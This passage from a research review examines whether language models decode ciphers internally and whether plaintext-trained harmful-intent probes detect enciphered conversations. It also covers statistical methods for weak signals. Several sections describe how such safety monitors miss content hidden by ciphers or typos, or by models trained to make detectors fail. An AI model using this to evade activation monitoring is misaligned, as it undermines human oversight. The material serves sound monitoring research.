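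Accuracy results suggest that models find it hard to reason in a cipher even when they can read it. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, prompted and fine-tuned up to ten models to solve maths problems while reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. Accuracy could drop significantly, even with ciphers the models could translate accurately into English. Even frontier models struggled with lesser-known ciphers. They reasoned well in ROT-13, the cipher Fang and Marks used, so that study tested a favourable case. Models performed better with ciphers that appear more often in their original training data, and improved only slowly with more fine-tuning.

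If a model did all its thinking in English and only swapped letters at the end, an unfamiliar cipher should damage its spelling more than its maths. The drop in accuracy suggests that the written steps help the model reach its answer, and that they help less in an unfamiliar cipher. But small enciphering mistakes could also cause the drop, because every garbled word becomes part of the input for the next step. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

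A lens may also recover less English from rare ciphers. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model's hidden states are more similar to those for English when it reasons in a widely used language than when it reasons in a rarer one. If ciphers behave similarly, a lens would work best on common ciphers, which are already the easiest to break without one.

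A researcher could test reading separately by substituting a word that the model did not choose. They could stop the ROT-13 model in the middle of the Sally Ride question, replace the ciphered "California" with the ciphered "Oregon", and let it continue. Just before the replaced word, the hidden state should still indicate California. If the state at the end of the word matched the concept vector for "Oregon", the model must have read the ciphertext. If it then answered Salem instead of Sacramento, it would have used what it read.

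## Do detectors trained on plain text recognise the same content in cipher?

A detector trained on plain text can recognise the same kind of content in cipher, at least when the model has learned the cipher. In the main experiment, a detector of harmful intent did little better than guessing on enciphered conversations. After the researchers taught the model the ciphers, the same detector did almost as well as on plain text. This is good evidence that the model represents something about the enciphered text in the same form it uses for plain text, but it may represent only the topic that way.

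Unlike a probe trained on ciphertext, one trained only on plaintext cannot have learned the key. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on English sentences to detect text about household appliances, then applies it unchanged to "Gur jnfuvat znpuvar sybbqrq gur xvgpura", which is ROT-13 for "The washing machine flooded the kitchen". If this sentence scores high and ROT-13 sentences on other topics score low, the model probably represents it with some of the same features as English text about appliances.

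Most of the available detectors come from safety research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes developed from diagnostic tools into monitors for models in use, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies them to requests for help with hacking. Probes add little computation because they reuse numbers the model already computes.

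### Five ciphers, before and after training

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained probes to detect harmful intent in conversations about biology with Llama 3.1 8B. Their new probe, SC-TopK, takes a weighted sum of the attention outputs from all layers at each token t, which gives a score z_t. It then averages these scores over windows of 16 tokens. In training, the score for the whole conversation is

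score = average of the 8 highest values of (z_t + z_t₋₁ + … + z_t₋₁₅) / 16

The averaging is meant to stop a single alarming word from triggering the detector. They also tested three older probes (Softmax, Attention and SWiM), which combine the token scores in other ways.

They then enciphered text with five character-level ciphers and applied the probes, without retraining them, to the original model and to a version they had trained on the cipher. The table gives the probes' AUROC on each version of the model, where 50% is guessing.

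| Cipher family | SC-TopK | Softmax | Attention | SWiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters as numbers | 61.3 → 98.0 | 63.2 → 98.0 | 61.2 → 97.8 | 62.4 → 96.5 |
| Letters as grid coordinates | 61.5 → 97.1 | 61.2 → 96.6 | 57.3 → 96.5 | 61.7 → 96.5 |
| Reordered letters | 62.0 → 98.8 | 59.3 → 98.6 | 64.4 → 98.9 | 62.2 → 98.2 |
| Swapped neighbouring letters | 64.2 → 98.9 | 61.0 → 98.8 | 67.2 → 98.7 | 66.2 → 98.9 |
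| Random letter substitution | 61.5 → 98.7 | 57.0 → 98.7 | 59.3 → 98.8 | 61.7 → 97.8 |

SC-TopK scored 99.90% on plaintext. The paper gives 98.85% as its best result on ciphertext, although its detailed results go up to 98.94%. All four probes improved by similar amounts, so the finding doesn't depend on the new way of combining scores.

The before-and-after comparison is the best part of the design. The cipher and the probe stayed the same, so the rise must come from the change in the model. A feature of the visible text, such as its length, cannot explain it alone.

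### Could the original model read the ciphers?

He and colleagues infer from the low scores that the original model could not interpret the ciphers, and from the high scores that the trained model could. They report no separate test of decoding, so this reasoning is partly circular.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B could not decode Base64 and that none of the models it tested could decode ROT-13. A model that fails on ROT-13, the best-known letter cipher, is unlikely to already know a randomly shuffled alphabet. To test whether the probe's success depends on the trained model decoding the text, the researchers could ask that model to write out the plaintext, then check whether the probe does better on the texts it decodes correctly.

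The scores before training range from 57% to 67%. He and colleagues call them near chance, but they are too high to be luck if the test was as large as their main biology test, which had about 7,000 harmful conversations and 11,000 harmless ones. With that many conversations, the AUROC from pure guessing would typically differ from 50% by about half a point.

Length is one possible cause. A long conversation is still long in cipher. Because SC-TopK depends on the highest-scoring windows, a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Most of the ciphers also leave some punctuation or spacing visible, and these may differ between harmful requests and ordinary chats.

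The model may also have read a little of the text. Averaged over the four probes, the score before training was 64.6% for swapped neighbouring letters and 59.9% for random substitution. Models can partly read scrambled words, which could explain the difference. But the other reordering cipher averaged 62.0%, the same as writing letters as numbers, so the evidence for partial reading is weak. Testing an irreversible cipher that preserves length and punctuation would show how much of the roughly 60% score comes from format.

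### Recovering a topic takes less than recovering the words

Each conversation has a single label, so the AUROC doesn't show how much of the text the model recovered. The score averages the eight highest windows, which can overlap almost completely and fit into 23 consecutive tokens. Conversations in this area of safety testing average about 3,000 tokens, so less than 1% of a conversation could produce a high score. In use, He and colleagues replace this average with a running average, but that also depends mostly on a few dozen tokens. A model that had recovered a few telling words could therefore score about the same as one that had deciphered the whole text.

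The choice of harmless conversations matters just as much. He et al. have two main biology tests and don't say which one they used for the ciphers. The first contrasts harmful biology conversations with everyday chats, so a detector could do well just by recognising biology. The second contains only biology conversations, some harmful and some not. SC-TopK averaged 98.21% over the two tests, but a version trained only on English scored 99.88% on the English part of the first. The cipher experiment's plaintext score was 99.90%, which suggests that the experiment used the first test.

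Distinguishing harmful from legitimate biology is much harder. On AUROC restricted to low false-positive rates, SC-TopK scored 68.3% on this second test, compared with 96.0% on the first. Repeating the cipher experiment on the second test would show whether the trained model recovers more than the topic.

Even on plaintext, it is often unclear what such a detector responds to. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with the same phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified only 20.6% of one set of these rewrites as harmless, but 96.0% after they rephrased the same content. A probe like this could respond to an enciphered request even if the model had recovered little more than "how to make".

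Vocabulary also affects detection. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most telling words lowered a probe's AUROC from 100% to below 10%. A score that far below 50% means the probe usually ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones.

Some probes detect more than individual words. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested probes on harmful and harmless prompts that share the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a computer process. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 15 to 20 points of AUROC. On a second collection, the advantage ranged from 3 to 20 points, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

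A detector that relies on keywords is not necessarily worse for studying internal decoding. If a probe responds to "virus" both in English and in cipher, that is closer to showing that the model recovered the word than a response to general intent would be. He et al. plot token-by-token scores for some plaintext conversations. Similar plots for the enciphered versions would show whether the peaks fall on the same words.

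### Which side of the conversation was in cipher?

The probes score tokens from both the user's message and the model's reply. He and colleagues enciphered both when they taught the model a cipher. For the test, they describe enciphering only the user's message and don't say whether the replies were also in cipher.

The replies were probably not the original ones in plain English. If they had been, the probe could have detected harmful content in them even with the untrained model, and the first score should have been far above 60%. If the test used enciphered versions of the original replies, the probe's input was only ciphertext, and the result is about the model's reading of ciphertext.

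If the models instead wrote new replies, the trained model was probably writing in cipher. Models can represent a plain word just before they write it in cipher, so some of the signal might come from the model planning its reply. The probe could also respond to signs that the model was about to refuse.

Scoring only the user's message would remove this problem, because the hidden states there cannot contain anything from the reply. The probe already gives a running score at every token, so this requires no retraining.

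### Lessons that link ciphertext to plaintext

The cipher training included examples of encoding and decoding, which may have taught the model to represent ciphertext similarly to plaintext in its hidden states. The result therefore shows that a model can learn such representations, but not that it would form them for a cipher it learned in some other way.

The result is still not trivial, because the lessons came from ordinary chat conversations without labels for harmful intent and so could not directly teach the model to trigger the probe. The probe most likely responds to the content of the ciphertext. If the lessons taught the model to turn ciphertext into the states it uses for plaintext, that still counts as recovering the content, even though the model learned it through training.

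An earlier experiment suggests that models can learn such a connection from similar structure. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) trained BERT on English and on "Fake-English", a disguised copy that shared no vocabulary with English. When BERT learned a task in Fake-English, the skill transferred very well to English. The paper attributes such transfer to the two languages' similar structure.

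A foreign language is a bit like a cipher that the model learned in its original training, so researchers can test a detector on it without first teaching the model a cipher. He et al. trained SC-TopK only on English conversations, and it reached an AUROC of 99.88% on English and 99.66% on other languages. Names and technical terms look alike in many languages, which may have helped.

Further training can also change how a model represents plaintext, but this doesn't necessarily break a probe trained on the original model. Tsatsos found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees across eight further-trained models, yet a probe from the original model lost at most 1.1 points of AUROC on its main test. A linear probe's score depends only on the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's weights, so the rest can change without affecting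 the score.

### A study in which plaintext training was not enough

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports a nearly opposite result for Llama 3.1 70B. After the model was taught several ciphers, a probe trained only on plaintext had limited success at detecting harmful content in new ones. Adding a single family of ciphers to the probe's training data greatly improved detection. The final probe, trained on several ciphers, was at least 96.8% accurate on ciphers absent from its training data.

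The paper interprets the improvement as evidence that the model represents harm independently of the cipher. But its benchmark contains no harmless ciphertext, so the probe could instead have learned to classify all ciphertext as harmful. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of refusal, where four models refused between 91% and 99% of harmful prompts written in look-alike characters. Testing harmless prompts in the same characters is the only way to tell whether a model is responding to the request or to its odd appearance.

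The plaintext-only probe's poor result is also ambiguous, because accuracy depends on a threshold. If all ciphertext scores lower than plaintext, a probe may label every enciphered text harmless even though it ranks the harmful ones higher. Thresholds can transfer badly even between collections of plain English. Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in one collection, and it caught only 19 to 34% in another. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but it can't be computed within a cipher that has no harmless examples. The two studies also used different hidden states. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* took them from one layer at the last token, while He and colleagues took them from every layer at every token.

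The same study found that smaller models reasoned poorly in a cipher they had been taught. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which He and colleagues detected harmful intent almost perfectly. The training differed between the two studies, so the results may not conflict, but it is also plausible that a model can represent the topic of an enciphered text without being able to reason about its details.

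### When the detector misses

Ordinary typos can make a plaintext-trained probe miss content that the model still understands. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added about three small typing errors to each message and read the hidden state at its last token. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious messages, down from 97.4% without the typos. In a separate check of three models, which also included much heavier typos, an automated judge found that the models still understood what the user wanted in 94.6% of cases. A probe's miss on ciphertext is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to decode it.

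Despite this loss, AUROC fell only from 99.80% to 99.25%. In the cipher experiment, the gap between plaintext and the trained model's best result was about one point. The probes are different, so the loss at low false-alarm rates may not be similar, and He and colleagues don't report that figure for the ciphers. Researchers can also train models to make such detectors fail, so a negative reading is weaker evidence than a positive one.

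Much of the damage from typos comes from where the probe reads the hidden state. A typo changed the state most at the altered token, and the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message and trained a probe on the state at the end of that text. The loss shrank from 12 points to 0.6. A cipher experiment could likewise add the same neutral sentence after every plaintext and ciphered text and read the state there.

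## How much can a weak or noisy signal show?

A weak signal can be good evidence that a model decodes a cipher if the signal clearly exceeds a suitable control and the researcher did not have to search many layers to find it. Even then, it may be unclear whether the model recovered a few words fully or many words partly.

In a hypothetical experiment, 30 ciphered words each occur in 15 sentences, making 450 occurrences. The weak trend in *ICL CIPHERS* came from the same number of words and texts. At each occurrence, a probe trained on plaintext tries to identify the original word among the 30 candidates, and it is right 14% of the time. As a control, the researcher uses a new random key for every sentence, so the model has no key to learn. The probe is still right 9% of the time, presumably because the context sometimes reveals the word. On the plaintext sentences, it is right 71% of the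 time.

### Rescaling the score

Blind guessing among 30 words would succeed 3.3% of the time, so 14% is more than four times chance. But over half of that advantage remains when there is no key to learn. A rescaled score takes account of this by placing the result between the control and the plaintext ceiling:

rescaled score = (result − control) / (plaintext ceiling − control) = (14 − 9) / (71 − 9) ≈ 0.08

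A score of 0 means the probe did no better than in the control, and 1 means it did as well as on plaintext. Here the probe scored about 0.08 on ciphered text.

The probe's 14% accuracy could mean that the model fully recovered the word at 8% of the occurrences, or about 36 of the 450, and recovered nothing at the rest. The probe would then have its plaintext accuracy of 71% on the recovered words and the control accuracy of 9% on the others, which averages to 14%. A slight shift towards the right word at every occurrence could produce the same score.

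The result also depends heavily on the control. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 open-weight models for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. They calculated what share of the signal before the answer remained when the prompt did not ask for the fact. Part of the signal seemed to remain when they subtracted the score for always guessing the most common answer. When they instead subtracted the best score achievable using simple features, such as the word's length and its letters regardless of order, the remaining share for the last letter was −0.01, or practically zero.

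A low ceiling makes the rescaled score unstable. If the probe scored only 12% on plaintext, the same five-point difference would be 167% of the possible gain, mainly because the probe hardly works on this model. The three raw scores should therefore always appear next to the rescaled one.

### How many independent observations are there?

If all 450 occurrences were independent, the usual 95% interval for the difference between 14% and 9% would be

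5 ± 1.96 × √(14 × 86 / 450 + 9 × 91 / 450) ≈ 5 ± 4 percentage points

This interval runs from about 1 to 9 and excludes zero, the usual sign of statistical significance. But the 15 occurrences of "harbour" all stand for "machine", so they are closer to repeated measurements of one word than to 15 separate tests. If the model links these two words for some unrelated reason, the probe gains at many of the occurrences at once.

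To allow for this, the researcher calculates one difference per word, which is the probe's accuracy on that word with the fixed key minus its accuracy in the control. Suppose the 30 differences average 5 points and have a standard deviation of 15. The interval is then

5 ± 2.05 × 15 / √30 ≈ 5 ± 6 percentage points

The factor is 2.05 instead of 1.96 because 30 words give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval now runs from about −1 to 11, so the data don't rule out zero decoding. On the rescaled score, the range is roughly −1% to 17%.

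The correction can be much larger in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied it to DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Miller uses a formula that works for groups of any size:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of observations, s_ic is score i in group c, and s̄ is the overall average. The triple sum covers every pair of scores from the same group. It is positive when scores in a group tend to be high or low together, as they would be for repeated occurrences of an easy word.

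Hidden states from the same text are also related. Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tested whether different kinds of prompts left different geometric traces in GPT-2, using 15 prompts of each kind and 60 generated tokens per prompt. Tests that treated every token as independent overstated significance by a factor of 4 to 16. Two measures based on angles between vectors were highly significant in most of the 20 runs when Korun treated each token as a separate sample, but in at most one run when each prompt was a sample. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every row of data as a sample would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

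Adding words is the most reliable way to narrow the interval. With 60 words instead of 30, the margin in the invented case would fall from 6 points to about 4. More sentences for the same 30 words would reduce only the chance variation within each word, not the differences between words. If the experiment uses a single key, the researcher should also repeat it with others, because one random set of substitutes may be unusually easy.

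Thirty words are few even for this calculation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, grouped or not. One alternative is a bootstrap over whole groups, which the Python library *evalci* (2026) provides. The researcher would draw 30 words at random with replacement, keep all 15 occurrences of each, recalculate the difference, and repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. This method treats the word as the unit, but it too becomes less reliable with few words.

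### The best of 32 layers

So far the example has assumed a single layer. A researcher who tests 32 layers at the 5% level and reports the best one has many more chances of a false finding. If the layers were independent and the model had decoded nothing, the chance of at least one significant result would be

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

The true chance is lower, because each hidden state contains most of the previous one, but it is still well above 5%. Picking the best layer also exaggerates the size of the effect. In the invented experiment, the standard error is about 2.7 points per layer, so the best of 32 independent layers would show a difference of almost 6 points on average by luck. If the 5-point difference came from picking the best layer, it would be unremarkable.

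*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis did not correct for testing many locations. The paper reproduces this mistake using a BERT network with random weights. Some of the many combinations of layer and direction still correlated, at the 5% significance level, with whether a film review was positive.

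The usual remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and measure the result on another. In the example, the researcher could split the 30 words into three groups of ten and test each group only at the layer that worked best for the other 20 words. Every word then counts towards the final result without being used to choose the layer at which it is tested. The split has to be by word, because a lucky match between "harbour" and "machine" would otherwise appear in both the data used to choose the layer and the data used to test it.

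Choosing a layer by its score on the test data inflates results by varying amounts. Acharya and colleagues tested 12 layers per model and found that this would have raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.9 points. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found a larger effect in networks trained on recordings of electrical brain activity. The best layer's score rose by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, choosing on the test data reversed the conclusion about whether the chosen layer beat the output layer. One of their test sets came from only four people, and having so few independent units probably makes it more common for a layer to score well by chance.

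A stricter significance threshold is another option. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which probes models for signs that a question lacks necessary information, divides the 5% level by 49, the number of layers in its largest sweep for the main test. Its weakest main result still passes easily. In the invented experiment, dividing by 32 would make only differences of more than about 9 points significant.

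The researcher can also repeat the whole search on networks with random weights and record the best layer's score for each. With B random networks, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A p-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least 20 random networks. In the paper's test with 100 random networks, probes for positive reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks.

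Choosing the layer on plaintext alone gives a fair test, because the ciphertext has no influence on the choice, but it can underestimate recovery. Deciphering may take several layers, so the model might not recover a ciphered word until well after the layer where the plaintext word is clearest. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found a similar problem with probes trained on textbook wording and applied to other styles. AUROC fell by an average of 0.095 when the layer could differ between styles, and by 0.160 when it was chosen on textbook data alone.

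### Why a real signal can look weak

A model can decode some text quite well and still produce a small average difference. One reason is that a ciphered word is often split into several tokens. The model has processed all of "znpuvar" only at its last token, "var", so a researcher who averages the scores of all three tokens loses up to two-thirds of the signal. Acharya and colleagues could read a word's last letter much more accurately from its final token (31 points above their control) than from the average over all its tokens (18 points above). For the first letter, the average worked better.

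The information may also appear at a different position in the text. In the same experiment, the probe predicted a word's length no better than the control at the word itself. When the prompt asked for the length and included three solved examples, the probe's accuracy just before the answer was 38 points above the control's. If a model similarly deciphers "znpuvar" only once it needs the word for its answer, a probe at "var" will miss the deciphered word.

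A readout fitted to the wrong layer also weakens the signal. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared social-bias probes across the layers of GPT-2 and BERT. On its harder test, the last layer was never the best, and choosing a better one raised AUROC by 0.9 to 6.0 points. With ciphertext, if a word's hidden state comes to resemble that of the plaintext word only at layer 20, a probe fitted at layer 10 may not work there, so the researcher needs a separate plaintext-trained probe for each layer.

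Averages also hide differences between words. Suppose that accuracy rises by 50 points for three of the 30 words and does not change for the other 27. The average difference is 5 points and the standard deviation is about 15, as in the invented case. The interval for the average would still include zero, but the probe would be right about nine times out of 15 for each of those three words, compared with once or twice in the control. Luck is very unlikely to explain these results, even with 30 words tested. Publishing one number per word makes such a pattern visible, and a sensible next step would be to test the same three words in new sentences.

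Averaging over questions can similarly hide a model's successes. If the model deciphers one question in ten and fails at the rest, its rescaled score will be about 10% at best. The questions it answered correctly probably include more sentences whose context gives the word away, so a researcher who looks only at those questions should select the control sentences in the same way. The model may also reach some correct answers without using a plaintext word internally, as Gemma perhaps did with Base64.

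### What can a null result rule out?

Suppose the probe had scored 9% on both the ciphertext and the control. The model may have recovered nothing, or the readout may have failed to detect what the model recovered. To help distinguish these cases, the researcher can apply the same readout to plaintext and to a cipher the model is known to read. The researcher confirms that the model can read the cipher by asking it to write out the plaintext in a separate run. For a small model that can't reliably read any true cipher, words split into letters are a reasonable substitute.

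| Plaintext | Cipher the model reads | New cipher | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Not informative | No signal | The readout does not work on this model |
| Signal | No signal | No signal | The readout may miss words recovered from ciphertext |
| Signal | Signal | No signal | Evidence against recovery large enough for the test to detect |

Plaintext alone is not enough, because a model may represent a deciphered word at a different position or in a slightly different form. The two ciphers should also produce about the same number of tokens per word, as in any cipher comparison.

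*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into programs, found no effect in its main comparison and ruled out two technical explanations for that result. But it did not test a case with a known effect, so it is unclear whether its method could have found one.

Even when both tests succeed, the experiment may be too small. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a null result in physiological data, even though the checks with known effects had worked. A later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any effect of plausible size.

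In the invented cipher experiment, a result of 0 ± 6 points would rule out a true difference above 6 points, or about 10% of the possible gain. It would be good evidence against the model recovering half the words, but no evidence against it recovering one in twenty. If the true difference were 5 points, an experiment with 30 words would give a significant result less than half the time. The researcher would need just over 70 words to raise that chance to 80%.

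A researcher can also measure sensitivity directly by replacing a random 10% of the ciphertext states with the states for the same words in plaintext and rerunning the whole analysis. If the analysis does not detect this artificial recovery, it could not have detected a similar amount of real decoding.

### What do hidden states add to the visible output?

For practical uses such as monitoring, hidden states must also provide information that an observer can't get from the text and the model's reply. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this for wrong answers in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, and their way of reporting it would also suit cipher experiments.

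They gave two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two tasks in computer security. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer was wrong if it included a number that did not exist. The other was a multiple-choice test. For each task, they trained a detector on five kinds of information: the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and signs of uncertainty such as token probabilities and disagreement between repeated answers. They then added the score of a probe on the hidden states. The gain is

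Δ = AUROC(visible information + hidden states) − AUROC(visible information)

where "visible" includes token probabilities, which not every user can see.

| Task and model | Visible information | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
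| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

All four gains are above zero, but they are much smaller than one would expect from the hidden-state scores alone. On the recall task, Qwen's hidden states alone reached an AUROC of 0.94 but added only 0.0016 to the visible information, because that information already gave 0.99. The catalogue number in the answer gave 0.98 by itself.

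An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so these gains can also be expressed as a share of the gap between the AUROC from visible information alone and 1. The shares are 14%, 14%, 16% and 24%, in the order of the table. Hidden states therefore removed a fairly similar share of the remaining ranking errors in three of the four cases. Reporting both measures is useful because the raw gain shows how much the detector improves, and the share accounts for how little room it had to improve.

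The gain depends on how good the comparison is and on the type of probe. When Li and colleagues left out the signs of uncertainty, the multiple-choice gains rose to 0.26 for Qwen and 0.22 for Llama, although the combined detectors became slightly worse. When they instead added Llama's full written response to the visible information, Llama's gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network reduced Qwen's multiple-choice gain to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero.

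Their procedure also avoids the problems described earlier. They fixed the layer in advance at 70% of the model's depth. On the recall task, Qwen's 8,664 answers came from only 1,508 prompts, so they kept all answers to the same prompt together when splitting the data and when calculating the intervals.

A fair comparison must give both methods the same chance of scoring well by luck. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* subtracts the best score among four text-based baselines from the best score among 29 layers, and notes that this would give a slightly positive margin even if the hidden states added nothing. Its main probe for correct answers on Qwen3-1.7B had a margin of only 2.4 points, within the variation between parts of the data.

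A probe can also be compared with one trained on a different model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On standard tests, probes on the model's own states did no better than probes on other models' states. In a cipher experiment, the other model should be one that cannot read the cipher. If a probe on its hidden states recovers the content just as well, the signal probably does not come from deciphering.

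Whether hidden states add useful information is a separate question from whether the model decoded the text. If a model deciphers a message and repeats it in plain English, it has decoded the message, but its hidden states may add nothing for someone who can read the reply. Hidden states could also improve a detector by indicating that the model is confused, even if they contain none of the plaintext.

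### A checklist for reporting

A report of a hidden-state experiment on ciphertext should give:

- the cipher, the number of tokens per ciphered word, and how often the model can write out the plaintext when asked
- the readout, the data used to fit it, and the position and layer at which it was applied
- every layer, position and readout tried, including those that found nothing, and how the final ones were chosen
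- the raw scores on ciphertext, the control and plaintext, next to any rescaled score
- the number of different words, occurrences, texts and keys, with an interval that treats words or texts as the units
- the result for each word, and separate results for correct and wrong answers with matching controls
- for a null result, the score on a cipher the model can read and the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect
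- for a detector, the AUROC of the visible information, of the hidden states and of both together, with an interval for the gain
- which of the four claims about decoding the result is meant to support (computable, simple to read out, recovered or used)
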